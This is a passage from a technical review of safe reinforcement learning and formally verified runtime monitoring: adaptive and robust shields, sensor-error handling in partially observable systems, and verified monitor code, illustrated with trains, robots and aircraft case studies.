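The printed formula also applies to gentle braking commands, where it has a mistake. It multiplies the command by the upper bound on the gain, but the danger when braking is that the gain is low. The four case studies use other formulas, so the mistake doesn't affect their results.

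Besides the usual facts about the invariant, the designer of an adaptive shield has to prove that tightening a bound never makes a state that satisfied the invariant violate it. Otherwise, even a correct tightening could leave the train in a state where the shield has no safe action available.

### How measurements tighten the bounds

The train sometimes receives a measurement of its actual acceleration that contains a random error. Feng and colleagues assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ. Averaging n measurements reduces the standard deviation of the error to σ/√n. To get an upper bound that is wrong with probability at most ε, the shield adds a margin of z·σ/√n to the average, where z depends on ε. If ε is one in a million, z is about 4.75.

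Suppose σ is 0.1 and the train is coasting, so that u is 0 and the measured acceleration is the offset plus the error. A single measurement needs a margin of 0.48, which is too wide to be useful here. Averaging 100 measurements reduces the margin to 0.048. To estimate the gain, the shield subtracts one measurement from another taken under a different command, which cancels the offset.

Each new bound has some chance of being wrong, and the shield deducts that probability from a fixed safety budget. Once the budget runs out, the shield stops updating the bounds. The main theorem assumes that the starting state satisfies the invariant, that the initial bounds are correct, and that the environment fits the model for some value of the unknowns. If these assumptions hold, the whole run, however long, obeys the safety rule with a probability of at least 1 minus the initial budget.

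A separate policy, which the agent can learn, decides which measurements to average and how much of the budget to use. This policy must not have access to the measured values. If it did, it could take 100 measurements and keep only the most favourable one, and the calculated error probability would be meaningless. For a similar reason, the shield can't use the same measurement in two control cycles. The first use may have influenced where the train went next, so the train's new position can carry information about the measured value.

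The method can also handle an unknown function, such as the slope of the track at each position, if the designer supplies a limit on how quickly its effect can change. If the slope's effect changes by at most 0.002 m/s² per metre, the agent can still use a measurement from 100 metres back by adding 0.2 m/s² to it. Averaging many old measurements reduces the noise but increases the error from the changing slope, so the agent has to balance the two.

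### The four case studies

Feng and colleagues compared three agents: one with an adaptive shield, one with a fixed shield that never updates its bounds, and one with no shield. They used four simulated tasks:

- In Sisyphean Train, a train goes up and down the same hill. Its brakes provide 4 m/s², but the slope may cancel up to 3 m/s² of that. A shield without measurements can rely on only 1 m/s², which means 450 metres to stop from 30 m/s.
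- In Versatile Train, the track changes every episode. One version has uneven tracks and an accurate sensor, and the other has smooth tracks and a noisy sensor.
- In Crossing the River, a robot has to find a bridge at night. Its lamp reveals the bridge only from within 5 metres.
- In Revisiting ACAS X, an aircraft has to work out whether an approaching aircraft follows the collision-avoidance rules.

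The table gives averages over three training runs. The returns come from tests after training.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield | Test crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisyphean Train | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Versatile Train, uneven track | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 | 0 |
| Versatile Train, smooth track | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
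| Crossing the River | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Revisiting ACAS X | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

Neither kind of shielded agent crashed. The adaptive shield recovered about half of the return lost with the fixed shield on the hill, and most of it on the other train tasks and the aircraft task. The robot with the fixed shield never crossed the river, because the bridge's position always remained too uncertain. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it detected the bridge.

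The gain depends on how tight the statistical bound is. On the hill, the shield calculated its margins with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. With the looser Chebyshev inequality, the return fell to 5.4, no better than with the fixed shield.

In the aircraft task, the guarantee can depend on whether two pieces of evidence are independent. The agent can receive evidence that the other aircraft is following the rules from a radio call and from its flight path. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being falsely reassuring, which is too high for a safety budget of 1 in 10 million per episode. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 1 in 100 million chance that both are falsely reassuring, which fits the budget. This multiplication would be wrong if a common fault could affect both.

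The researchers also tried larger budgets. With a budget of 0.1 per episode, the train on the smooth track raised its return from 9.1 to 10.2 but crashed an average of 124 times during training. This is consistent with the theorem, because a 10% risk in each of at least 4,000 episodes would allow 400 crashes or more.

The shield added less than 15% to the training time. The prover needed little or no help with 27 of the 32 facts that the designers had to prove for the four tasks. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can prove each of the others in under an hour. The simulators satisfied the shield's assumptions by design, so the results show how much an adaptive shield can gain when those assumptions hold.

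*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require a handwritten model. A neural network estimates hidden quantities such as friction from the agent's recent motion, and conformal prediction supplies the safety margin. The guarantee is weaker because the theorem relates the average rate of violations to the network's prediction errors and doesn't prove that the agent always obeys the rule.

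### Every probability in a set

For systems with finitely many states and random outcomes, the unknown part of the model is the transition probabilities. Robust shielding, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published in June 2026, replaces each probability distribution with a set of distributions. The result is a robust MDP, a game in which the agent chooses an action and an adversary then chooses the worst distribution from the set. The minimal risk of a state that isn't already bad becomes

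V(s) = the minimum over actions a of the maximum over P in the set of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′).

Suppose we know only that each of the corridor robot's moves fails with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2. At distance 2 with 3 units of charge, its risk is 0.028 if the true failure probability is 0.1, but 0.104 in the worst case. If the robot starts there and the risk limit is 0.1, no robust shield exists, even though the robot would be well within the limit if the true failure probability were 0.1.

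The shield uses the same kind of risk budget as the earlier one, but the average of the new budgets must stay within the current budget for every distribution in the set. In the two-branch example with the coin toss and a limit of 0.5, the agent could assign a budget of 1 to the left branch and 0 to the right because the coin was fair. If the probability of landing left can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the average could reach 0.6, so the shield rejects this assignment. The left branch can receive at most 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and the agent may take the risky action there with up to that probability. If the coin is actually fair, the total risk is then at most about 0.42, so the shield restricts the agent more than the limit requires.

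The soundness theorem states that every policy that follows the shield keeps its risk within the limit for every distribution in the set. The shield also always leaves the agent some way to continue. The optimality theorem states that for every policy that is safe across the whole set, some policy that follows the shield earns almost as much reward. Any loss comes from errors in calculating the minimal risk. For example, suppose the calculation overestimates this risk by at most 0.001, the estimate for the starting state is 0.099 below the limit, and the total return always lies between −10 and 10. The loss is then at most 0.2.

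When the shield reads a simplified state, the optimality theorem also requires each simplified history to correspond to only one real history. Soundness doesn't require this.

### Learning the set from samples

The sets come from data. If a move fails in 10 of 100 trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for its failure probability runs from about 5% to 18%. With 1,000 failures in 10,000 trials, it runs from about 9.4% to 10.6%. The guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct at once. For an overall confidence of 95% with 1,000 transitions, each interval therefore needs a confidence of 99.995%, which makes it roughly twice as wide.

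No number of trials can prove that an outcome never happens, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the possible outcomes of each action are known or that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, for example, the program can rule out further outcomes once its lower bounds on the probabilities of the outcomes it has observed add up to more than 99%.

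The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and *Pac-Man*. In one *Pac-Man* version, the probability of meeting the ghost had to stay below 5%. In one grid-world version, an agent that touched a bomb had to have at least a 99% probability of reaching a medic within ten steps and staying there for another step. The researchers took from 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. They compared robust shields with shields built from the true probabilities and shields built by assuming the observed frequencies were exact.

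The robust shields met the safety requirement at every sample size for which they could be built. With few samples they were cautious and the agent earned less reward, but with more samples its reward approached that of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. Agents whose shield used observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes. In the *Pac-Man* version where moves sometimes went in the wrong direction, small samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield existed. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a 99% threshold, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof.

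### Who collects the samples?

The samples came from a simulator that could try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. A real robot can't collect data this way without accidents. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) studies an agent that has to learn the probabilities while it acts. The agent knows which outcomes are possible, counts how often each one occurs, and by default recalculates its shield every 1,000 episodes.

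If the data place an action's risk between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one permits it. But a blocked action produces no data, so a robust shield may keep blocking an action that is safe. In one study, this could stop learning altogether, so the researchers let the agent choose a random action, without the shield, 5% of the time. This produces the missing data but leads to some safety violations during training.

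The experiments covered five tasks, with 100 training runs for each setting. In a task where a gravity well pulls the agent in, an agent without a shield earned the most reward but ended with a policy that was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. The adaptive shield reduced this to about 4%, close to the 4.5% for a shield with the true probabilities. But the agent earned a reward of only 8.3 with the adaptive shield, compared with 19.9 with the true probabilities.

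In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes, although the robust shield had a limit of 5%. In most steps no action met the limit, so the shield could only permit those close to the safest. Frequently visited states also looked safer, but only because their intervals were narrower. The shield therefore kept the agent on a familiar but imperfect route.

### What each method assumes

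All three methods replace the assumption that the model is correct with the assumption that the truth lies somewhere in a set.

| Method | What has to be true | What the proof gives | How cautious the agent has to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model update learning | One candidate is accurate, and the remaining candidates always have a safe action in common | The agent never breaks the rule | It must satisfy every candidate not yet eliminated |
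| Adaptive shielding | The equations have the right form, the initial bounds are correct, and the measurement errors follow the stated distribution | The whole run is safe with a probability of at least 1 minus the budget | It must allow for the worst values within the current bounds |
| Robust shielding | The finite model has the right states, and the set contains the true probabilities | The risk stays within the limit, with the same confidence that the set is correct | It must allow for the worst probabilities in the set |

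Model update learning gives the strongest guarantee but depends most on a good guess, because one of a finite number of candidate models has to be right. Adaptive shielding covers a continuous range of models and works with noisy sensors, but someone must find the invariant and justify the form of the equations. Robust shielding requires the least insight into the physics but the most data. For the 4,624 states in the *Pac-Man* safety model, 20,000 samples per state come to more than 90 million for each available action.

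The methods also respond differently when the environment changes during a run. Model update learning never restores a discarded model. If a car discards its icy-road model on a dry morning and the road freezes that evening, the car no longer allows for ice. Adaptive shielding only tightens its bounds, so a bound on the braking rate may become false as the brakes wear. Robust shielding can tolerate changes within its set of probabilities, because the adversary may choose new ones at every step, but it does this by never becoming less cautious during a run.

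Both adaptive methods can reset to the full set of candidates or the original bounds. Fulton and Platzer reset whenever the agent begins a new part of its task, and Feng and colleagues reset at the start of every episode in all but the Sisyphean Train study. On a real machine, engineers would have to decide how often to reset, based on how quickly brakes wear or roads freeze.

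## What if the agent cannot observe the state exactly?

A monitor needs numbers for the gap to the next car and the speed to check that the gap exceeds the braking distance. In most experiments so far, it read them directly from the simulator. A real car has to estimate them from radar or camera images, and every estimate contains some error. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on what the engineers know about that error.

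### Sensors with a known maximum error

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) adapts ModelPlex monitors to sensors whose readings are always within Δ of the true value. The original model monitor checks whether the model can lead from the old values to the new ones. The new monitor checks whether the model can produce the new reading from at least one possible true value within Δ of the old reading.

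Suppose the water tank holds 10 litres, the control period is 1 second and Δ is 0.1. The sensor reads 9.4 and the controller chooses an inflow of 0.3. The true level is between 9.3 and 9.5, so a second later it should be between 9.6 and 9.8. The monitor therefore accepts any reading from 9.5 to 9.9.

This check alone doesn't make the tank safe, because the level that explains the readings may not be the real one. The safety proof must show that, after every cycle, all levels within Δ of the new reading satisfy the invariant. At a reading of 9.4, this limits the inflow to 0.3, because the true level may already be 9.5, the next reading may be 0.1 too high, and a level 0.1 above that reading must still fit in the tank. If the controller meets this condition from the start, the sensor's error stays within Δ, and the monitor accepts each step, then the true state provably satisfies the invariant.

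### Why readings must agree with one another

A monitor that compares only two consecutive readings at a time can miss a slow drift. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an aircraft must avoid an intruder flying at a constant speed of 0.5, and the speed sensor may be off by 0.1. Two correct readings can therefore differ by up to 0.2, so the monitor has to accept any such pair. If the sensor reports 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72, the monitor accepts both consecutive pairs, even though the first and last readings differ by 0.27 and cannot both be within the sensor's error.

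| Reading | Speeds that fit this reading | Speeds that fit all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.55 |
| 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.82 | none |

A speed of 0.52 fits the first two readings and a speed of 0.65 fits the last two, so both pairs pass, but no constant speed fits all three. Mitsch and Platzer prove that, over n steps, the true value can drift by up to 2Δ(n + 1) from the model's prediction without triggering an alarm. After ten steps this limit is 2.2, more than four times the intruder's speed.

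Their solution is to store the two ends of the range in the last column and update them with each reading. If the model predicts a change, the range moves accordingly. This detects the drift at the third reading. The range also tends to narrow over time, so the controller can use a smaller safety margin.

Allowing for sensor error makes a monitor's formula longer. The tank's monitor grew from 19 operators to 100 and the train's from 74 to 206. A ground robot's monitor had 10,980 because the program that simplifies the formula ran out of time. In simulations of the tank with random disturbances, 94% of the steps the monitor accepted followed the model. Sensor noise can hide small deviations, so the monitor cannot catch all of them.

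The theorems don't cover a broken sensor whose error exceeds Δ. Mitsch and Platzer leave such faults to sensor fusion, which compares several sensors and corrects outliers.

### Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning

Many learning agents take camera images as input, and an image doesn't directly contain the positions that a dL monitor needs. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) presents Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), a method that puts an object detector between the camera and the monitor.

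Training the detector takes one picture of each object that matters for safety and one picture of the background. A program pastes the objects onto the background at random positions, with varied rotations and reflections. Because the program sets these positions, it can generate any number of images with the objects' locations already labelled. A small neural network trained on these images estimates how likely each point is to be the centre of an object. The detector reports an object wherever this probability peaks at 0.5 or more.

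The agent then learns as usual, with a check at every step:

1. The agent receives the whole image and proposes an action.
2. The detector converts the image into a list of positions.
3. A controller monitor, derived from a dL proof, checks the action against these positions.
4. If the monitor rejects the action, the program replaces it with a safe action chosen at random.

The detector can ignore everything that affects only the reward. In one test environment, the agent collects Xs and avoids Os, and the detector locates only the agent and the Os. The agent has to learn about the Xs from the image.

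A fixed replacement would give the agent no reason to avoid unsafe proposals, so Hunt and colleagues choose the replacement at random, which makes the outcome of an unsafe proposal uncertain. However, the replacement is drawn from the same distribution for every unsafe proposal in a given state, so the agent still can't learn that some are worse than others.

The method rests on four assumptions:

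- The detector places every safety-relevant object within a distance ε of its true position, and the designers know the maximum number of objects.
- The starting states are safe, and every state that the agent reaches through safe actions offers at least one safe action.
- The model of the environment allows every change that can really happen.
- The model of the controller correctly describes what the agent's actions do.

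The first theorem is that, under these assumptions, every state the agent reaches is safe, both during and after training. The second is that if the learning algorithm converges to the best policy, then with the check on it converges to the best safe policy. Its proof uses the same argument as the one for perfect filters, and relies on the unstated assumption that the algorithm still converges when the check is on.

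Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with plain proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in four environments. The table gives medians over at least four training runs.

| Environment | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL | Unsafe actions in training, PPO | Unsafe actions in training, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect Xs, avoid Os | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
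| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

In the last environment, an agent must act unsafely to earn the highest reward. Hitting an obstacle removes it and creates new messes, and the agent earns points for cleaning them up. VSRL never exploited this loophole. But the plain agent ended with slightly less reward than VSRL, so it hadn't learned to profit from the loophole either. Hunt and colleagues report that both agents struggled with this task, so the experiment doesn't show how much reward VSRL gives up when breaking the rule would earn more.

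### Are the assumptions mild?

The assumption about the detector is hard to accept as "mild and reasonable for most practical systems to satisfy," which is how Hunt and colleagues describe their assumptions.

The first theorem applies to the objects' detected positions, not their true positions. To protect the real objects, the rule also needs a margin for the detector's error, which one of the paper's examples includes. In the earlier cruise-control calculation, a car needed a gap of 10.75 metres to accelerate safely. If the detected gap can be wrong by 0.5 metres, the car needs a detected gap of 11.25 metres.

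The proof also never uses the bound ε. Instead, it assumes that the detected positions themselves change as the model predicts. Suppose the detector places a parked car at 20.0 metres in one image and 20.1 in the next. The error is small, but a model in which parked cars stay still doesn't allow the change. Mitsch and Platzer avoid this problem by giving their model a separate measurement step with its own error.

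A bound on position errors may not give a useful bound on speed errors. If a program estimates speed from two images taken 0.1 seconds apart, and each position can be off by 0.1 metres, the speed can be off by 2 m/s. The bound also doesn't cover objects that the detector misses.

In the four test environments, every object has a constant size and looks much like its training picture, so a fixed error bound is plausible. On a street, the error depends on the situation. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that camera images may blur at high speed and laser pulses may reflect away at certain angles. They add that worst-case bounds can require strong assumptions, and that a hand-picked bound can't support a formal guarantee.

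Geng and colleagues divide the possible states into regions and use conformal prediction on recorded runs to calculate an error bound for each region. They tested this on a simulated car that uses images to climb a hill and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with laser sensors. In both tests, their predictions of where the car might go were tighter than those of an earlier method whose bounds varied only with time. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) also uses conformal prediction, and calculates a single margin that covers a family of temporal-logic rules, so users can switch between these rules without recalibrating the monitor.

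Conformal bounds require new runs to resemble the recorded ones. Geng and colleagues assume a fixed controller, but a learning agent keeps changing its behaviour, which changes the situations its camera records. Outside a simulator, justifying the error bound for such an agent may well be harder than proving the rest of the theorem.

### Shields for sets of possible states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives only an observation, and several states may produce the same one. If the model is finite, the shield can handle this uncertainty without an error bound by keeping a list of all the states the agent might be in. After each action, it works out which states could follow from those on the list and keeps only the ones that could have produced the new observation.

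Suppose the corridor robot's sensors establish that it has 3 units of charge but not whether it is 2 or 3 steps from its dock. Waiting would be safe at distance 2 but not at distance 3, so the shield permits the robot only to move toward the dock.

A list of states can be unsafe even if each state on it is safe by itself. Suppose a robot has 1 unit of charge and its dock is one step away, but it cannot observe whether the dock is to the left or the right. It could reach the dock from either position, but no single move works for both. The elimination therefore has to run over sets of states, and the corridor robot's 22 states form more than 4 million sets. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) limits this growth by building smaller shields for parts of the problem.

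*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) stresses that the winning region doesn't depend on probabilities, as in an ordinary safety game. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the model just has to include every real transition, like the abstraction in a safety game. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model needs exactly the right transitions, because otherwise its only route to the goal might be one that doesn't exist in reality. Carr, Junges and colleagues combined such shields with deep reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022).

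Carr and colleagues tested this on six grid tasks with 5,000 training episodes each. An episode could contain at most one violation. In two of the settings, they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either all at once or by applying it less and less often. The table gives averages over the six tasks.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
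| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Removing the shield gradually let the agent learn from its mistakes while still preventing most of them. This suggests that how training ends partly determines how much an agent depends on a shield, though the agents still caused a few violations. Giving the agent the list of possible states without the shield helped it learn but didn't keep it safe.

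### When the detector's error rates are known

Treating every possible state alike can make a shield useless. If an image classifier occasionally confuses any two positions, for example, the shield can rule out almost no positions. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) therefore use labelled data to estimate how often the classifier gives each answer in each state. Because the data are limited, they calculate a confidence interval for each of these probabilities. The shield then tracks a range of probabilities for each state and permits an action only if it is safe with probability at least β throughout those ranges.

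In their example, there are two states, and the probability of being in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The classifier then gives an answer that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new probability of state 1 is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1 and β is 0.6, the shield blocks it. A shield that used the midpoint of every interval would put the probability at 0.73 and permit the action.

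Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on TaxiNet, in which an aircraft uses a camera to follow a runway centreline, and on a grid with hidden obstacles. A run counts as "stuck" if the shield blocks every action. The table gives results over 200 runs, with each shield set to minimise failures.

| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Single estimate of each probability | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
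| TaxiNet | Intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacle grid | Single estimate of each probability | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacle grid | Intervals | 6% | 80% | 14% |

Carr and colleagues' shield blocked almost every action on both tasks, and on TaxiNet its winning region was empty. The interval shield was more useful, but its failure rate of one in four is far from safe.

The formal guarantee is weak too. The intervals are correct with a chosen confidence, and if they are, a run of H steps is safe with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. Here γ is the lowest probability, across all actions the shield would permit with perfect sensors, that an action keeps the system safe for one step. Even with γ = 1 and β = 0.95, the highest β in the experiments, the guaranteed probability of staying safe over TaxiNet's 20 steps is only 36%. The interval calculation was also too slow for the two larger tasks, which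 have 82 and 344 states.

The error rates are separate for each state, so they remain valid when the agent learns a new policy and visits different states. They may become wrong if fog or a dirty lens makes the classifier less accurate.

### Learning the monitor's model from data

Scarbro and Mangal assume that the engineers know how the system's state changes. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn this from simulated runs that record the true states. Their model, an interval hidden Markov model, has hidden states, observations and a range for each transition probability, but no separate actions. After each observation, the monitor reports the highest risk of a violation within the next few steps that these ranges allow.

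To use its data efficiently, the program looks for observation sequences whose highest and lowest possible risks are far apart, and collects more runs from those situations. In one test with a simplified set of states, the program produced an equally good monitor this way after exploring about two-thirds as many states.

The intervals provably converge to the true probabilities as the number of runs grows, if the designers have given the program the right set of states. But the theorem doesn't specify how many runs are enough, so it can't guarantee that the intervals contain the true probabilities after any given number of runs. Scarbro and Mangal's confidence intervals do guarantee this, at a chosen confidence level.

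Skurka and colleagues compared their monitors with an ideal one that knows the true probabilities but receives the same observations. In a task with two robots and 1,001 states, a monitor that used a single estimate for each probability underestimated the risk in almost half the cases. The interval monitor almost always overestimated it, which is the safer error. But it sometimes underestimated the risk in a board-game test where the program lacked some of the state variables.

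In a larger robot task with 2,161 states, the interval monitor took 20 milliseconds to produce a risk estimate, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the single-estimate monitor. Learning the interval model took about 110 seconds. The method did worse on the two largest models, which describe an aircraft landing on a runway with ground traffic. With 10,760 states, every monitor's estimates were far from the ideal ones, perhaps because violations were too rare in the data. With 21,520 states, the full experiment didn't finish within 12 hours.

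## Is the monitor's own code correct, and can the network be proved safe instead?

ModelPlex derives a formula about real numbers, but a robot runs a program, and translating the formula by hand, as Fulton and Platzer did, can introduce errors. One remedy is to extend the proof from the formula down to machine code. Another is to prove that the learned network always satisfies the formula, so that no monitor has to check its actions at runtime.

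### How rounding can defeat a correct formula

The running example in *VeriPhy* is a robot that drives along a corridor and must not hit anything. It may drive at speeds up to V if its distance d from the nearest obstacle satisfies d ≥ εV, where ε is the longest time between two decisions. Otherwise it has to stop. The model assumes that the robot can stop instantly, which is nearly true of a slow robot.

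If V is 21 cm/s and ε is 0.22 seconds, the robot can cover 4.62 cm before its next decision, so a distance of 4.6 cm is too short. A processor that keeps only two digits of every result would round 4.62 to 4.6, evaluate 4.6 ≥ 4.6 as true, and let the robot drive into the obstacle. Real processors keep many more digits, but they still make rounding errors, which can build up over a long formula.

Interval arithmetic stores each quantity as a lower bound, always rounded down, and an upper bound, always rounded up. Here the product lies between 4.6 and 4.7. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown.

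| Distance reading (cm) | Ordinary rounding | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | reject | false |
| 4.6 | accept, wrongly | unknown |
| 4.7 | accept | true |

The program treats "unknown" like "false" and stops the robot. The robot may therefore stop unnecessarily, but the program never accepts an action because of a rounding error.

*VeriPhy* applies this method to 32-bit whole numbers. The test robot measures speed in millimetres per second and time in milliseconds, which gives distances in micrometres. At 250 mm/s and 220 ms, the product is exactly 55,000 micrometres, so this rule needs no rounding. Overflow is the greater danger here, because in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic a sum that is too large wraps around to a negative number, which could turn a rejection into an acceptance. The toolchain performs each operation with 64 bits and replaces any result that doesn't fit in 32 bits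 with infinity.

### From the safety proof to machine code

The toolchain takes a dL model with a safety proof and an untrusted controller, and produces a program that repeats four steps:

1. Ask the untrusted controller for a command.
2. Evaluate the controller monitor. Unless the answer is "true", use the fallback action instead.
3. Send the command to the motors and read the sensors again.
4. Evaluate the model monitor on the new readings. Unless the answer is "true", leave the loop and hand over to recovery code, which has no proof.

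This model monitor uses conditions from the safety proof, so it is looser than the water tank's, which required the level to match an equation exactly. When the robot has driven at speed v for time t, t must be at most ε and the remaining distance must be at least v(ε − t). At 20 cm/s, 0.2 seconds into a 0.22-second cycle, the robot needs only 0.4 cm. A reading can differ from the predicted distance by several centimetres without causing an alarm if the robot still has enough room.

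The verification uses three theorem provers because KeYmaera X has no theory of machine numbers, and HOL4, which supports the compiler, has no theory of hybrid systems.

| What the proof establishes | Prover |
|---|---|
| The model is safe, and so is the four-step loop around the untrusted controller. | KeYmaera X |
| Whatever interval arithmetic accepts is also true of the real numbers. | Isabelle/HOL |
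| The program, written in the language CakeML, carries out the loop correctly. | HOL4 |
| The compiler's machine code does what the CakeML program does. | HOL4 |

An error in KeYmaera X could undermine everything below the first row. The researchers made it export its proofs and wrote a separate proof checker, which they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. The proofs run to about 200,000 steps, and checking them inside Isabelle would take days, but a compiled version of the checker takes 6.5 seconds for the corridor robot.

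People still have to trust several things:

- the cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, about 12,000 well-tested lines, and some definitions that the researchers translated between them by hand
- the parser that reads the exported proofs, and the solver that decides facts about real arithmetic
- the compiler's assumptions about the processor
- the drivers for the sensors and motors
- the barrier that keeps the untrusted controller from writing to the monitor's memory

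The assumption about sensors is the weakest. The compiled program treats each reading as exact, although the test robot's distance sensor could be off by 3 cm. The researchers left a margin of about 3 cm for such errors, but the theorem doesn't show that this is enough. Intervals could in principle account for sensor error as well.

In the experiments, a small robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi computer started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove at 10 to 25 cm/s. A correct controller never triggered the controller monitor. When a faulty controller switched to top speed near the obstacle, the fallback took over about 4.6 cm away, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from the obstacle. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it. Each control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the distance sensor's driver was slow, so the monitor was not the bottleneck.

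In simulation, small sensor disturbances did not trigger alarms, but large ones and a maliciously moving obstacle did. According to the text, the fallback kept the robot safe in these runs, but a caption describes a collision caused by the environment. Either outcome is consistent with the proof, which guarantees an alarm when the model fails but does not guarantee a safe recovery.

The toolchain also produced monitors for a train and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* mentions another test in the AirSim simulator and later work that supports a wider range of models.

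### Verified monitors for temporal rules

An LTL monitor is a finite automaton, which is easy to program correctly. More expressive languages need more complicated monitors. Metric first-order temporal logic adds time limits and data, so it can express a rule such as "whenever a customer requests a refund, an employee answers that same request within three days". The monitor has to store every open request and match each answer to the right one.

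*A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider, Basin and colleagues, 2019) proves a monitoring algorithm correct in Isabelle/HOL and extracts a running program from the proof. The paper also uses this program for differential testing, which runs several programs on the same input and compares their outputs. When the outputs differ, the verified program shows which answer is right.

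The first version implemented a simplified form of the algorithm used in MonPoly, an efficient but unverified tool, according to Schneider and Traytel's proof document *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (dated February 2026). Basin, Dardinier and colleagues then verified an optimised monitor for a richer logic in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* (2020). Zingg, Krstić and colleagues added rules that refer to themselves in *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules*. The researchers had to extend the correctness proof for each extension.

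It takes less work to leave the monitor unverified and check its answers. In *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues (2024) use a monitor that outputs a proof with every verdict, and verify only the program that checks these proofs. Programmers can then optimise the monitor freely, but the system has to produce and check a proof for each verdict.

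*Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that generates a new proof for every rule. In the Lola language, the user writes equations for streams of values. In one example, a drone's monitor raises an alarm if the altitude is below 200 at the previous, current and next steps, so it has to wait one step for the final value.

The compiler translates the equations into a Rust program and adds annotations for an automatic verification tool. Lola's definition refers to the entire history, but the program keeps only the last few values, so the compiler adds a second memory that keeps every value. The proof shows that the program's small memory always matches the most recent part of the full one. Since the program never reads the full memory, the compiler can delete it once the proof is complete. The monitor is proved to compute the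 right output and never crash, provided the computer has enough memory.

Compilation took less than ten milliseconds. The proofs took much longer, and the time varied greatly between runs on the same rule.

| Monitor | Runs | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Drone altitude | 20 | median 225 seconds, never more than 10 minutes |
| Network traffic | 20 | median about 15 minutes, longest nearly 90 |
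| Drone flight phases | 10 | four runs succeeded in 6 to 16 minutes, two ran for more than three hours without finishing, and four crashed or were inconclusive |

The flight-phase rule originally divided by an input that could be zero. The verification tool detected this, and Finkbeiner and colleagues rewrote the rule without division. Such a proof can't detect a rule that is merely unwise. For example, the altitude rule uses 0 for missing values. At the first step there is no previous altitude, so the verified monitor raises an alarm after two low readings instead of three.

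### Proving that the network obeys the monitor

A verified monitor still has to run in every control cycle. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) instead use the ModelPlex controller monitor before the system runs, as the specification for the network. They search for an input that satisfies the invariant but makes the network choose an action the monitor rejects.

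If no such input exists, the network can replace the controller in the dL model, and the safety theorem holds for runs of any length, by the same induction as for ModelPlex. The network's behavior in states that violate the invariant doesn't matter, because the system never reaches them.

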